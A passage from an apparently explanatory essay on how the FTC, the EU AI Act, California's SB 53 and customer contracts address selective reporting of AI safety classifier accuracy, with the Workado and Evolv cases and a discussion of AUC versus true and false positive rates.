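In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive claims about any product, including a safety classifier. Its case against Workado involved something close to selective reporting. The company sold a detector of AI-generated text, mostly to marketers and other writers, and advertised it as 98.3% accurate. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, the figure came from a real test of the underlying model, which students had built for an undergraduate thesis. But the students had trained the model on research abstracts, and it achieved 98.3% only on academic text. Their published results for other text included an accuracy of at most 74.5% and a TPR of 53.2%.

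Even the FTC, in its account of the case, gave the detector's true positive rate (TPR) without its false positive rate (FPR). The complaint describes the detector as barely better than a coin toss at identifying AI-generated marketing text, and an FTC press release gives 53% as the accuracy rate. If the 74.5% accuracy and 53.2% TPR come from the same balanced test, the FPR was only about 4%, whereas a coin that flagged 53% of AI-generated text would also flag 53% of human writing.

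Workado agreed to settle without admitting or denying the allegations, and the FTC made the order final in August 2025. The FTC's *Decision and Order* allows the company to make claims about its detectors' effectiveness only if they are not misleading and have sufficient support "in light of the entire body of relevant and reliable evidence". The company must also keep its test data, confusion matrices, and any tests that contradict its claims. These terms would plausibly prohibit it from citing a true figure while ignoring worse ones, but they bind only Workado and include no fine.

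The order also leaves most of the evidence out of public view. The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) describes a requirement to post a statement of the supporting evidence within a day of making a claim. The final order doesn't include this requirement, although one of its definitions still refers to it. Two advocacy groups asked the FTC to require independent testing, but it declined.

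According to Holyoak (2024), then an FTC commissioner, the FTC alleged that Evolv, which sells AI weapons scanners to schools, made false or unsupported claims that its scanners could detect all weapons and ignore harmless items. A scanner that did both would sit at the top left corner of a ROC plot. The settlement bars Evolv from misrepresenting detection or false alarms, as KSL's *FTC settles with weapons detector company used in Utah schools* reports, and lets some schools cancel their contracts. Holyoak objected to the cancellation right, but it resembles the warranty that Grossman proposed, because a seller that exaggerates risks losing the sale.

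Neither case settles what would happen to a developer that published a correct AUC, described the test accurately and left out a weak TPR at low FPRs. The FTC can treat an omission as deceptive if it is likely to mislead the claim's audience about something that matters to them. The argument for deception might be good if a school read "AUC 0.95" as "95% accurate", but it would be much weaker for a bank whose engineers knew what AUC leaves out.

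In August 2026, the FTC (2026) finalized orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay $930,000 over false claims about an AI marketing service. It has also subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. A proposed FTC policy on the "suppression of accuracy" in AI systems concerns the content of AI outputs rather than published test results. Noble and Tsukayama (2026) oppose the policy in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, arguing that the government should not decide what is true.

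### European and Californian rules

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to declare accuracy levels and the relevant metrics in the instructions for use. The Act lists hiring, education and law enforcement among its high-risk uses. It does not list an ordinary chatbot's safety classifier, but the rule could cover one that is part of a high-risk product, such as a recruitment tool. These duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 for most listed uses.

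Where the duty applies, an AUC alone would probably not satisfy it, because the instructions must be complete and must describe foreseeable circumstances that affect accuracy. But the Act doesn't specify a metric or an FPR, so a developer could still argue that its preferred figure was the relevant one.

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, and developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. The code's safety chapter covers the most capable models and lists input and output filters as possible safeguards. The chapter therefore applies to classifiers like Anthropic's and OpenAI's, but not to a moderation filter that a small company sells separately. Developers that sign the code must report their evaluations and safeguards to the EU's AI Office, and publish summaries where needed to assess or reduce serious risks. They must generally use independent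 external evaluators, but they can choose and pay the evaluators themselves.

The code doesn't prescribe a ROC curve or a TPR at a fixed FPR, so leaving one out of a public summary would not automatically breach the code. Leaving one out of an answer to regulators is riskier, because the Act allows the Commission to fine a general-purpose model's developer for incomplete or misleading answers to a formal request for information. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

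California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with very large amounts of computation. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and, when they release a new model, summaries of their risk assessments. They must say how far outside evaluators were involved, but they don't have to use any. Managing catastrophic risk includes classifiers meant to stop such a model from helping with biological weapons, but not filters for insults.

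SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it. A true but selective figure could breach this rule if it misled readers about the safeguards. Suppose a developer said that its biology classifier caught 96% of dangerous requests, knowing that it caught 60% at the deployed threshold. The 96% might be true at another threshold, but the statement would mislead readers about the product. A clearly described AUC would be much harder to challenge, and the law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

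The size of the penalty matters as well as the wording. If hiding a weak result is worth $1 million to a developer and regulators would detect it 20% of the time, only a penalty above $5 million makes hiding it unprofitable. SB 53's maximum is $1 million per violation. At the same detection rate, a single penalty of that size would deter only developers who stood to gain less than $200,000, ignoring damage to their reputation. The EU's maximum for a company with a turnover of €10 billion is €300 million, which would deter far larger gains if regulators were willing to impose it.

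### What customers can put in a contract

Customers can set their own requirements without waiting for regulators. A bank that buys a safety classifier, for example, can require the completed form, choose the auditor, and reserve the right to cancel if the deployed system performs worse than promised. It should also require notice of any update.

Such terms would be a change from current practice for language models. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) finds that none of the provider contracts it examines guarantees a stable model or notice before a change. Anthropic promises 60 days' notice before it retires a model, but only in its documentation, not in its commercial terms. Four of the six providers offer fixed model versions, but even these may behave differently over time. OpenAI warns in its documentation that it changes its infrastructure a few times a year, which can alter the same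 model's output.

A contract can also tie payment to continued testing. *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (2026) proposes contracts that protect customers from a provider that secretly substitutes a worse model. The contracts use tests that stay valid however often the customer checks. A safety classifier's customer could test it each day on a few labelled items, both harmful and benign, and stop paying once there was strong enough evidence that its performance had declined.
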